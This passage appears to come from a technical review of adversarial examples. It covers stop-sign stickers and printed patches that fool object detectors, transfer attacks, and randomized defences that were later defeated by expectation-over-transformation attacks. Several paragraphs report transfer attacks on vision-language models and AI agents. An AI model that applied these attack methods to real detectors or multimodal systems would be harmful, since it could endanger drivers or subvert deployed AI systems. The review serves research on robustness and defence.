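Lu and colleagues next tried to remove the perturbations with simple image processing. One method halved each image's resolution and then restored its size, and the other smoothed away fine variation. With either method, Faster R-CNN again found the sign in all 10 images that they had perturbed one at a time.

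The patterns made from many frames lost little of their effect. On image files, the detector found these signs in 12 of 260 frames, compared with 27 after the change of resolution and 19 after smoothing. It found the third printed sign in 78 of 209 frames before these changes, 72 after the change of resolution, and 85 after smoothing.

They hypothesise that the two kinds of perturbation work differently. Tiny ones use a "numerical accumulation mechanism", in which many small changes add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier. Blurring cancels many of these changes. Obvious perturbations use a "pattern recognition mechanism", in which they contain shapes that the network recognises as something else, and these shapes are usually still recognisable after blurring.

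The results fit the idea but do not establish it. The patterns made from many frames were also much larger, and a larger perturbation would probably resist blurring better whatever its mechanism. A fairer comparison would include an equally large perturbation made from a single image. Many of the faint perturbations in the 2016 photographs also survived a printer and a phone camera, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis.

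### Signs that detectors consistently missed

In 2018, two groups produced printed signs that worked better. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. The detector may propose many overlapping regions around one sign, and a single correctly classified region can give the sign away, so they attacked all the regions together:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{F_i}\big(M_t(x'),\, y'\big)\Big] + c\,\lVert \tanh(x') - x_o \rVert_2^2.$$

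*M<sub>t</sub>* changes the sign's size, angle and position at random and pastes it onto a random background *x*. *L<sub>F<sub>i</sub></sub>* is the loss for the attacker's label *y′* in the *i*-th of *m* proposed regions. The last term keeps the pattern close to the original sign *x<sub>o</sub>*, and the tanh function keeps pixel values within the valid range. Faster R-CNN discards redundant regions in a step that has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the detector first and treated the regions it kept as fixed while they computed the next change.

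Chen and colleagues altered only the red part of the stop sign, so that people could still read the white letters. They designed one sign to be detected as a person, another as a sports ball, and a third to cause any mistake. From 15 indoor positions, the detector labeled the "person" sign as a person 87% of the time and failed to report a stop sign as its top answer 93% of the time. Fainter versions did much worse, with the "person" sign succeeding in only 13% of the photographs. All three strong versions failed when viewed from 60 degrees to the side. The search had not simulated the distortion from a slanted view, so this is a clear case of robustness that did not extend beyond the transformations chosen for the search.

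They then made three drives towards the strong versions in a car park at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 61 metres away, with a real stop sign alongside as a control. Across 1,217 frames, the detector recognised the real sign every time and a perturbed sign as a stop sign only once. It usually reported nothing where the perturbed sign stood, although it labelled the sign a person in 190 of the first drive's 405 frames.

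Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted the sticker attack to a later version of YOLO, which divides the image into 361 cells and makes five predictions in each. The loss they minimized was the highest stop-sign probability among these 1,805 predictions. When it falls below the detection threshold, the detector no longer reports the sign. Lu and colleagues had recommended this kind of objective in July 2017.

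The first perturbations by Eykholt and colleagues failed whenever the sign moved to a different part of the image, which supports what Lu and colleagues had said about detectors. To fix this, Eykholt's team placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. The penalty on the size of the change had also produced pixelated patterns that lost their effect with distance, so they replaced it with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting patterns were smoother and worked from further away.

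They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. Indoors, YOLO missed the sign in about 85% of the frames with either. Outdoors, both did worse:

| Outdoor test | Detector | Start of video | Perturbed sign detected | Clean sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, "person" | Faster R-CNN | 61 m | 1 of 405 frames | all |
| Chen and colleagues, "sports ball" | Faster R-CNN | 61 m | 0 of 445 | all |
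| Chen and colleagues, any mistake | Faster R-CNN | 61 m | 0 of 367 | all |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 59 of 215 | not given |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 84 of 230 | not given |

The posters in the first three rows are the strongest evidence in this exchange that a deliberate search can fool a detector over a long approach, because the real sign beside them rules out distance and lighting as causes. The YOLO figures are less secure because they lack such a control. The YOLO videos also began at 9 metres, well inside the stopping distance from 30 miles per hour, so they do not show whether the detector would miss the sign while a car at that speed still had room to stop.

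Both groups also tried their signs on other detectors. Of seven other models that Chen and colleagues list, six detected a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of their third sign, and the remaining one did so in 12. Their "person" sign did better, largely fooling three of the seven. Eykholt and colleagues' poster hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames, and their stickers hid it in 18.9%. These rates may overstate how well the attacks worked, because that version of Faster R-CNN reported only detections with at least 80% confidence, whereas Chen and colleagues counted any detection above 30%.

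Poor transfer helps explain the October result. The original stickers had to transfer from small classifiers to detectors, and even patterns built for one detector often fail on another. Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, as Lu and colleagues argued, but stickers can work on a detector if the search for the pattern includes that detector.

### Why not just cover the sign?

By this point, the perturbations were visible, unlike the noise on the panda. Chen and colleagues call theirs "overt" and say a person would probably notice them. One of their patterns has what looks like a tennis ball or baseball in a corner of the sign, which is at least consistent with the pattern-recognition hypothesis.

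Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why an attacker would go to such trouble. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign goes undetected in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with missing ones anyway. Goodfellow, who had worked on the 2016 photographs, co-wrote the paper.

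Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised research on defences, much of which assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an image. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need an altered image that nobody could distinguish from the original. They found no convincing case, and an attack on a road sign certainly doesn't require such an image.

One partial answer is that human drivers still obey a stickered stop sign, so it may stay in place for weeks, while someone would soon report a sign with a bag over it. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti for this reason, expecting people to ignore a familiar kind of vandalism. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can last longer or be easier to deny. But this advantage depends on how people react to the signs, and the road tests measured only the models' outputs.

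Ordinary vandalism is not enough to produce the effect either. Chen and colleagues show four unusual stop signs from a standard image collection, some with graffiti or stickers, and their detector recognised all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. But four chosen examples are not a controlled test. A better test would put a meaningless pattern of the same size and contrast as the adversarial one on the sign and measure how much of the effect remained.

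The objection is persuasive about the threat to a single junction. It is less persuasive about whether robust adversarial patterns exist, a question Lu and colleagues had called important whatever its practical use. The visible patterns matter to that question because they show that making an attack robust also made it easier to notice. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes the same trade-off across the field. An attack should be effective, hard to notice and robust to changing conditions, but existing methods usually sacrifice some of one quality to gain another.

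### Printed patches on newer detectors

Most later work uses patches, printed patterns that cover part of an object and can change its pixels by any amount. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compiled 94 types of patch, made with 13 attacks against 11 detectors, to hide people. It scores detectors by average precision, which measures both how well they find people and how well they avoid false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100%.

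Without a defence, average precision on attacked image files was 21.7% for YOLOv2 and rose with each newer version tested, to 65.1% for YOLOv7. But newer designs are not always harder to fool, since DDETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 4.6%, the lowest of all.

Zheng and colleagues then printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with a phone under different lighting, from up to 9 metres away and up to 90 degrees to either side. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back, so the patches lost much of their effect within 9 metres. They also worked less well in brighter light. Detection was worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where the defended detectors scored 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

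Patches designed only on a computer can lose nearly all their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested digital patches against YOLOv3 after printing them on an industrial machine costing about $35,000. The detector's confidence in a stop sign was 0.99 with the printed patch and 1.00 without an adversarial patch. The printed patch for a cup worked better, lowering confidence from 0.97 to 0.58.

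Yuan and Zhang tested two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, on patched traffic signs in 3D reconstructions of 28 real driving scenes. They subtracted the detection failures without a patch from the failures with one. The remaining failures fell off faster than in scenes built around a single object. They also fell off unevenly, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The two detectors failed in different places, even along the same path.

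A classifier gave photographs of printed patches the attacker's label 62.6% of the time when they were taken from less than a metre away and within 15 degrees of head-on. At the same distance but more than 45 degrees to the side, the rate was 0.2%. Beyond 3 metres, it was below 25% at every angle tested.

All of those patches came from a search that included EOT. Yuan and Zhang also made patches without EOT and tested them in reconstructed scenes, again with a classifier. These patches had almost no effect outside the view they were made for. Adding only blur, noise and compression to the search, or only the camera's loss of resolution, left the success rate close to zero from most viewpoints. Adding changes of size, position and perspective produced most of the improvement. Once these simulated changes were large enough to match those in the scene, widening them further gave no consistent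 gain.

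## Perturbations that survive changes they were not built for

An adversarial example built to survive one change may also survive others. Yuan and Zhang's printed patches gained little extra robustness this way, but faint perturbations in image files have carried over better, both to other kinds of image processing and to other models.

### Noise in the search, robustness to other changes

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, wanted perturbations that would fool models the attacker had never seen. They suspected that a network's gradient at one exact image is a poor guide, because it fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. They therefore averaged it over noisy copies of the image:

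$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla J(x+\xi)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla J(x+\xi_i).$$

Each ξ<sub>i</sub> adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. The attack then works like the basic iterative method, but uses the sign of *G<sub>σ</sub>* instead of the sign of the ordinary gradient. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 4 at the image itself, and −1, −3, 2 and −2 at four noisy copies. The ordinary attack raises the pixel, while the smoothed attack lowers it, because the average over the copies is −1.

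This is EOT with Gaussian noise as the only transformation. Wu and colleagues used 20 noisy copies and a σ of 15 levels. The perturbation's budget was also 15 levels, so the noise was about as large as the perturbation.

Wu and colleagues then made perturbations against one ImageNet classifier, DenseNet-121, tested them on another, ResNet-34, and measured destruction rates under rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The smoothed attacks had lower rates than the ordinary ones under all four, although noise was the only one of the four used in the search. They concluded that robustness can carry over from one transformation to another. In a later version of the work, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu and Zhu (2020) presented this only as speculation.

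Both versions plot the rates as curves, with no table of values. Judging by the scales of the 2020 plots, the highest rates for any method were roughly 25% for rotations of up to 30 degrees, 50% for noise, 60% for blur and 30% for compression. These are lower than the 80–90% that some transformations reached in 2016. One likely reason is that the count covers only examples that had already fooled a model they were not made for, which are presumably sturdier. Neither version shows how often the classifier misread images without adversarial perturbations after the same transformations, so some of the apparent survivors may be ordinary errors.

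The comparison between the two kinds of attack is more reliable than the rates themselves. In a related test with the same two models and budget, the ordinary iterative attack fooled ResNet-34 on 59.9% of images and the smoothed attack on 87.2%. The smoothed attack's successes therefore probably included images on which the model was harder to fool. Those images should have raised its destruction rate, but the rate was still lower than the ordinary attack's.

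The formula doesn't guarantee this result. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging over noise changes nothing, and the four-pixel perturbation that failed after a one-pixel shift would still fail. Any benefit must come from the curvature of real networks. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the gradient can change from one point to the next, and finds that other random alterations of the image also smooth the gradient in practice.

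### How far robustness carries over

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers that the 2018 curves lack. Their paper, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studies purifiers, programs that process an image to remove perturbations before it reaches the classifier. Each purifier can be treated here as a transformation. The researchers made untargeted perturbations with a budget of 4 to fool the classifier after one purifier, then tested them with others. The classifier was the same ordinary ResNet-50 throughout. The figures are the percentages of 500 images that it misclassified.

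| Transformation in the search | None | Averaging filter | Noise and blur | JPEG, quality 20 | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Unaltered images) | 0 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| None | 100 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| Averaging filter | 51.4 | 100 | 100 | 35.8 | 7.4 |
| Noise and blur | 72.4 | 99.8 | 100 | 39.4 | 7.8 |
| Diffusion | 87.6 | 94.2 | 96.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 |

DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images. The search in the last row used a faster program of the same type.

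Perturbations built to pass through the averaging filter also passed through the similar blur every time. They did better against JPEG compression than ordinary perturbations, but had almost no effect after DiffPure. They also failed on nearly half of the images when no filter was applied, a case the search had not included. The perturbations in the diffusion row were robust to a much broader range of changes. Wang and colleagues explain that a strong purifier leaves the attacker little to exploit, and a perturbation that works through what remains is also likely to get past weaker purifiers.

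How well robustness carries over therefore depends on which change the search includes, and it can carry over better from one change to another than in the reverse direction. This may explain why Wu and colleagues gained so much from noise, while Yuan and Zhang gained so little from noise, blur and compression when the real change was in viewpoint.

### Another model as another change

Athalye treated each rescaling of his cat image as a separate classifier. Conversely, moving an image to a different model resembles applying one more transformation, though the attacker may not know which one.

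Smoothing helped with this kind of change too. With the same number of gradient calculations, it raised the share of DenseNet-121's perturbations that fooled ResNet-152 from 50.1% to 80.6%. To see why, Wu and colleagues split a ResNet-34 gradient into its smoothed part and the remainder. A small step in either direction fooled ResNet-34. On DenseNet-121, a small step along the smoothed part still changed the answer, but even a large step along the remainder did not, apparently because the remainder depended on details specific to ResNet-34.

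Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had tried a more direct approach, which was to attack several models at once. For *k* models with output probabilities *J*<sub>1</sub> to *J<sub>k</sub>*, weights α<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1 and a chosen label *y\**, they solved

$$\arg\min_{x^*} \; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x^*)_{y^*}\Big) + \lambda\, d(x^*, x).$$

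The first term rewards a high average probability for the chosen label, and the second penalises distance from the original. This resembles EOT, but the average is over models instead of transformations. A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one model raises the average only slightly if the other models do not share it.

They used five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images that all five recognised, and always tested on a model left out of the search:

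| Search | Any wrong label | The attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four models | 94–100% | 11–46% |

Chosen labels thus carry over much less often than errors in general. The perturbations were large. Single-model attacks typically changed each number by about 23 levels, while attacks made against four models changed it by about 17 if untargeted and about 30 if targeted. The larger size does not explain the gain for chosen labels, because enlarging the single-model perturbations did not help.

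Liu and colleagues found part of the reason by mapping the labels each model gave to images around one photograph. The regions the models labelled correctly had similar boundaries, so a step that left this region for one model usually left it for the others. Further out, the models disagreed about which wrong label applied. This disagreement hinders targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular wrong label, but not untargeted attacks, which only have to leave the correct region.

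Wu and colleagues point out that similar boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because two models are equally similar to each other, yet perturbations can transfer much better in one direction than in the other. DenseNet-121's iterative perturbations fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while VGG-13's fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. Similarity could still matter a great deal, since some models are easier to fool than others and some produce more general perturbations, which could account for the difference.

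Perturbations made to produce a chosen label survive a change of image processing more easily than a change of model. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a budget of 16, perturbations made through the diffusion program produced the chosen label 82.3% of the time on average across purifiers and the unprotected classifier. When the classifier itself changed, the best of seven attacks produced the chosen label only 11.7% of the time.

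### Random crops and resizes

An attacker with only one model can vary the image instead. As in EOT, random crops, shifts and resizes keep the search from relying on one exact alignment. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) attributes poor transfer to perturbations that fit one model's gradient at one input too closely, so it optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image. Since shifting the image only shifts the gradient, blurring the gradient gives nearly the same result as averaging over many shifts. Combined with random resizing and an attack on four models, the method fooled eight defended systems that were not part of the search 82% of the time on average.

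Wang and colleagues compared attacks that used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16. Plain projected gradient descent fooled three other classifiers 6.2% of the time on average, while OPS, a 2025 attack that varies its inputs, fooled them 71.9% of the time. In this comparison, robustness to image changes and transfer between models went together.

### RAID: built for other models, then compressed and cropped

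In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built perturbations to transfer between models, without designing them to survive image processing, and then processed the perturbed images. Their targets were classifiers that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. These classifiers are usually called detectors, but they label whole images.

RAID is a collection of 216,000 perturbed images for testing these classifiers. Eddoubi and colleagues made the images using projected gradient descent on the average loss of seven of the classifiers. To test transfer, they left out one classifier at a time, attacked the other six, and tested the resulting images on the one left out.

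Their success rate does not count fooled images. It is based on the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a random generated picture a higher "generated" score than a random real one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The success rate is the percentage by which the attack lowers this value, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.19 counts as 80%. With a budget of 16, the results were:

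| Processing after the attack | Range across the seven | Average, three CLIP-based | Average, four convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7–97.6% | 93% | 73% |
| Random horizontal flip | 54.2–94.1% | 88% | 73% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 45.2–83.2% | 56% | 71% |
| Shrinking to 64 × 64 | 3.2–60.9% | 23% | 31% |
| Random 64 × 64 crop | 7.7–43.7% | 32% | 30% |

(CLIP is an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions. The images were originally 256 pixels square, and the last two operations enlarged them to that size again.)

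Flipping the images barely weakened the attack, and compression weakened it mainly on the CLIP-based classifiers. Shrinking and cropping removed most of the effect, and even the small effect that remained is probably overstated. Eddoubi and colleagues measured every fall from the AUROC on clean, unprocessed images, so their success rates include damage from the processing itself. If cropping alone reduced a nearly perfect classifier to guessing, the attack would score about 50% even if the perturbation had no effect. The compression result is more secure because the published rates imply that at least six of the seven classifiers still did worse than guessing, which compression alone would be unlikely to cause.

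Some of the transfer was also between similar classifiers. Perturbations made against one CLIP-based classifier fooled the other two at rates of at least 77.6%, but fooled two of the convolutional classifiers at rates of at most 5.5%. Perturbations made against either of those two convolutional classifiers fooled the other at rates of 93.3% and 99.3%, so leaving one out of the search still kept a very similar classifier in it. On nine classifiers outside the original seven, the full collection's success rates ranged from 12.6% to 81.1%. The lowest rate is similar to that of random noise in a separate test on the original seven, which averaged between 9.8% and 15.9% depending on the budget.

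Eddoubi and colleagues say that an attacker could add EOT to make the images withstand processing, but they expect, without having tested it, that this would reduce transfer to unseen classifiers. This is plausible because each extra requirement uses up part of a fixed budget, as in the four-pixel example. Yet Wu and colleagues' noise and the random resizes increased transfer between object classifiers, evidently because making the perturbation less specialised helped more than the extra requirements hurt. Classifiers of AI-generated pictures may differ because they rely partly on fine traces left by the image generator, and resizing can distort those too. Repeating the attack on the same seven classifiers with EOT would show whether it reduces transfer between them.

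### Carry-over from the choice of model

Some perturbations work on other classifiers even though the search that found them optimized for neither transfer nor robustness. Wang and colleagues studied this in adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. They compared plain projected gradient descent with OPS by average success rate on classifiers other than the one attacked.

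| Classifiers | Budget | Plain attack | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary | 16 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 4 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 16 | 37.2% | 48.5% |

With the smaller budget, the plain attack matched the specialised one among the adversarially trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models share weaknesses, so a plain attack on one also works on the others. To support this, they marked each number in an image by whether a model was sensitive to raising it, lowering it, or neither. The maps had almost nothing in common between ordinary classifiers, but they overlapped between adversarially trained ones, even when the network designs differed. Sharing a design was not enough for an attack to transfer, since perturbations made against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only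 0.4% of the time.

A transfer rate of 5.8% is low, but less so when compared with the plain attack's average success of about 30% on the classifier it was made for. The tie with OPS is weaker evidence, because OPS averaged only about 11% success even when attacking these classifiers directly. At the larger budget, OPS was ahead again.

With a budget of 16, plain perturbations made against an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, more than OPS achieved from an ordinary ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues take this as a warning that a budget of 16 is too generous, since a large distortion may confuse any model. But plain perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget and succeeded only 6.2% of the time, so size alone cannot be the cause. More likely, adversarial training removes much of the detail peculiar to one network from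 the model, roughly as Wu and colleagues removed it from the gradient.

### Models that combine images and text

Many vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, use an image encoder such as CLIP to turn the picture into numbers for the language model. Wang and colleagues swapped the encoder in one of them, LLaVA-1.5, and kept everything else the same. With a budget of 4, perturbations made against the ordinary CLIP encoder worked at most 0.6% of the time on three adversarially trained versions of it. Perturbations made against one adversarially trained version worked on the others 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with about 13% to 14% for direct attacks. All four encoders share an architecture and were used with the same language model, which must help perturbations transfer but doesn't explain why those made against the ordinary encoder transferred so much less often.

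Two other 2026 papers also found that perturbations transfer better between related encoders. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, perturbations made on one CLIP model disrupted about 84% of image-text searches on a second CLIP model. On ALBEF, a different kind of model, they disrupted 32% or 50%, depending on the direction of the search. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, which studies attacks on AI agents that handle prices, reports a similar drop in a preliminary test, from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 45% and 39% on two encoders outside the CLIP family.

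Attacking several models at once also helps here. In the same work, perturbations made on a single open model succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model, and those made on both together succeeded 41% of the time. Adding two more models raised the rate by only four points. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) combines three CLIP encoders with randomly varied inputs, and outperformed earlier attacks against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

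A single source model can be enough if the task is easy. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used only ALBEF as its source model, and its attack spoiled image captions from Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o about 67% of the time. An existing attack had reached 53% and 59%. These results are untargeted, since any caption that matched the picture poorly enough counted as a success. Both commercial models are also now old.

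### Chance or search?

The same perturbation can survive one change through deliberate search and another by chance, so the two labels apply only with respect to a particular change. Wu and colleagues searched for perturbations that survive noise, and the ones they found also happened to survive rotation. The RAID images came from a search over models, and their survival of compression was a by-product.

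This also narrows the disagreement over ordinary adversarial examples. An attack on a single unmodified image can produce a perturbation that survives later changes if the model used to compute it steers the search towards general patterns. Survival therefore depends on the model as well as the attack formula, as it did in the ballot tests.

Whether a perturbation survives by chance or by deliberate search can also depend on the attacker's intentions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, and notes that attackers can design their source models to produce high rates "rather than relying on luck". An attacker who picks an adversarially trained model to get a high rate is searching for robustness, even though they use the same formula as an attacker who leaves survival to chance.

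## Defences that rely on perturbations breaking

Slightly zooming or compressing an image often undoes an ordinary perturbation. A defence could therefore apply such a change to every input before classification, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the picture recognisable. Two groups tested this idea in late 2017 and reported encouraging accuracies. Within months, a third group attacked the same defences with perturbations designed to survive them, and accuracy fell to zero.

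### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each image from 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 330. They then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel square and filled the margins with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns for each image, and the network needs no retraining.

They tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all their networks classified correctly without it. The accuracies for Inception v3 were:

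| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware of it | Defence, attacker using 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.3% | – |
| Fast method, budget of 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are iterative methods that search for the smallest change that fools the network. Their perturbations were easy to undo, like the smallest ones in Luo and colleagues' cropping tests. In a separate test, enlarging the image by one pixel, from 330 to 331, raised accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. The fast method's cruder perturbations survived better, as they had in the 2016 photographs.

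For the last column, which covers 500 of the images, the attacker knew about the defence and computed each perturbation against 21 fixed combinations of size and position. This was enough to cancel the defence's benefit against the fast method, with the defended network scoring 32.8%, about the same as the undefended network against the ordinary version of that attack. Xie and colleagues did not use all 12,528 combinations because they considered that "computationally impossible".

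### Cropping, compression and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five input transformations with ResNet-50, which classified 76% of clean images correctly. The three simple ones were averaging the network's answers over 30 random crops, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variance minimisation, keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that fits them. The fifth, image quilting, replaces each small patch of the image with a similar one from a library of a million clean patches, so none of the pixels the attacker changed remain.

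When attackers ignored the defence, the network correctly classified 40–60% of perturbed images with random crops and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. Retraining the network on transformed images helped a great deal if the attacker had only the original network. If the attacker had the retrained network but still ignored the transformation, accuracy was 31–50%, depending on the attack and which of these three transformations the network used.

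Guo and colleagues thought that a strong defence should be random and have no usable gradient. An attacker would then have to fool the network under every likely version of the image, without knowing which way to change the pixels.

### The same defences against a better attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got around both properties in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They handled randomness with EOT, drawing new transformations at every step. For transformations without a usable gradient, they computed the gradient as if the transformation had left the input unchanged, a shortcut that Xu and colleagues later applied to a printer.

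With a budget of about 8, this attack cut the accuracy of the resizing defence from 32.8% to zero. It also made the network assign the attacker's chosen label to every image, even though an image counted as fooled only if the network misclassified it in all ten random draws. At the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, their best transformations had kept accuracy above 60%, but this attack reduced it to zero.

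Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, including these two. Seven of the nine made gradients hard to use but did not remove the images that fool the network. The group's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They did not undermine the results Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training, which still kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

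All of this assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, but not which random values it will use. According to a footnote, quilting may be more robust if the attacker lacks full details of the process.

### Why a known distribution gives little protection

When a defence draws its transformation *t* from a distribution *T*, its expected accuracy on a perturbed image *x′* is

$$A(x') = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,C(t(x'), y_{true})\,\big].$$

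This is an average over a distribution that the attacker can also sample from, so EOT can search for an image that makes the average small. Keeping the defence's next draw secret barely helps, because it comes from that same distribution.

The attacker does not have to try every pattern either. A finished perturbation that fails on at least 1% of the patterns has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 fresh random draws in a row, whether there are 12,528 patterns or a billion. Many of the patterns are also nearly alike, so a perturbation that works on one will often work on similar ones.

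Randomness protects a model if no single perturbation works under most of the random draws. If a defence picks one of two transformations with equal probability, and every perturbation within the budget survives only one of them, the attacker fails half the time. But the random choice offers no protection if some perturbation within the budget survives both.

There was good reason to expect such perturbations to exist for resizing. The defence enlarged images by at most about 10%, while EOT had produced two-dimensional images that stayed adversarial when rescaled by factors of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated and given added noise.

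### Harsher and more varied transformations

The best reply was to vary the transformations so much that no single perturbation could survive most of them. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined many weak defences into one random sequence. The defence draws on 25 transformations, including noise, reduced colour precision and changes to the image's frequencies, according to the team's account for a wider audience, NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*. The team could defeat each transformation every time when it was used by itself.

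Without a defence, ResNet-50 classified none of the attacked ImageNet images correctly. It classified 16% correctly with five random transformations per image and 36% with ten. Attacks aimed at a chosen label never succeeded against ten transformations. The team described the 36% as a 24-fold improvement on earlier defences, but much of that ratio comes from the low accuracy of the network used for comparison, an adversarially trained Inception v3 that scored 1.5%.

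NVIDIA also counts the computation an attack requires as part of the protection, by analogy with cryptography. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on its machines. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, reasoning that a defence is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Long computing times can deter some attackers, but they are a reliable barrier only if nobody can find a much more efficient attack.

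Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, looked for one. They had no access to the original code, so they rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16.

To attack transformations without a usable gradient, the BaRT team had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and had taken gradients from the imitation. Against the rebuilt defence, this approach left accuracy at 52.3%. Computing gradients as if the transformations changed nothing worked better, leaving accuracy at 36.5%. Using exact gradients where they existed and the imitations elsewhere lowered it to 25.2%. The imitations were poor partly because each output pixel could depend only on pixels less than 11 places away, while a crop can move part of a 224-pixel image much further.

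Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could. It drew on 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and an automatic search tuned how often and how strongly to apply them. Its accuracy was 70.8% under standard EOT but 6.3% under their improved attack.

Most of the difference came from noise in the search. When the transformations vary a lot, each draw gives a different gradient, and the average of a few draws can point in a poor direction. The improved attack averaged the network's raw outputs before computing the loss, gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that varied less, and carried over momentum from earlier steps. It still needed more than a thousand steps to become fully effective.

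This offers another explanation for a pattern in the original BaRT tests. With ten transformations, successive steps of the attack pointed in almost unrelated directions. BaRT's designers took this as evidence that no single perturbation could work against all the transformations, but a noisy search would produce the same pattern even if such a perturbation existed.

The table compares the tuned defence with adversarially trained networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

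| Model | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.4% | 0% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, random transformations gave real protection even against the improved attack. TRADES gave more protection on both datasets and reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. The Imagenette results cannot simply replace the 36% that the BaRT team measured on the full ImageNet, because Imagenette has only ten classes. But they do show that the team's attack was too weak to establish that figure.

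Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests of purifiers showed the same pattern. DiffPure stopped nearly all ordinary perturbations but failed against most of those found by a search that included a similar purifier. The attacker therefore did not need the exact purifier that the defender had chosen.

### The cost on ordinary images

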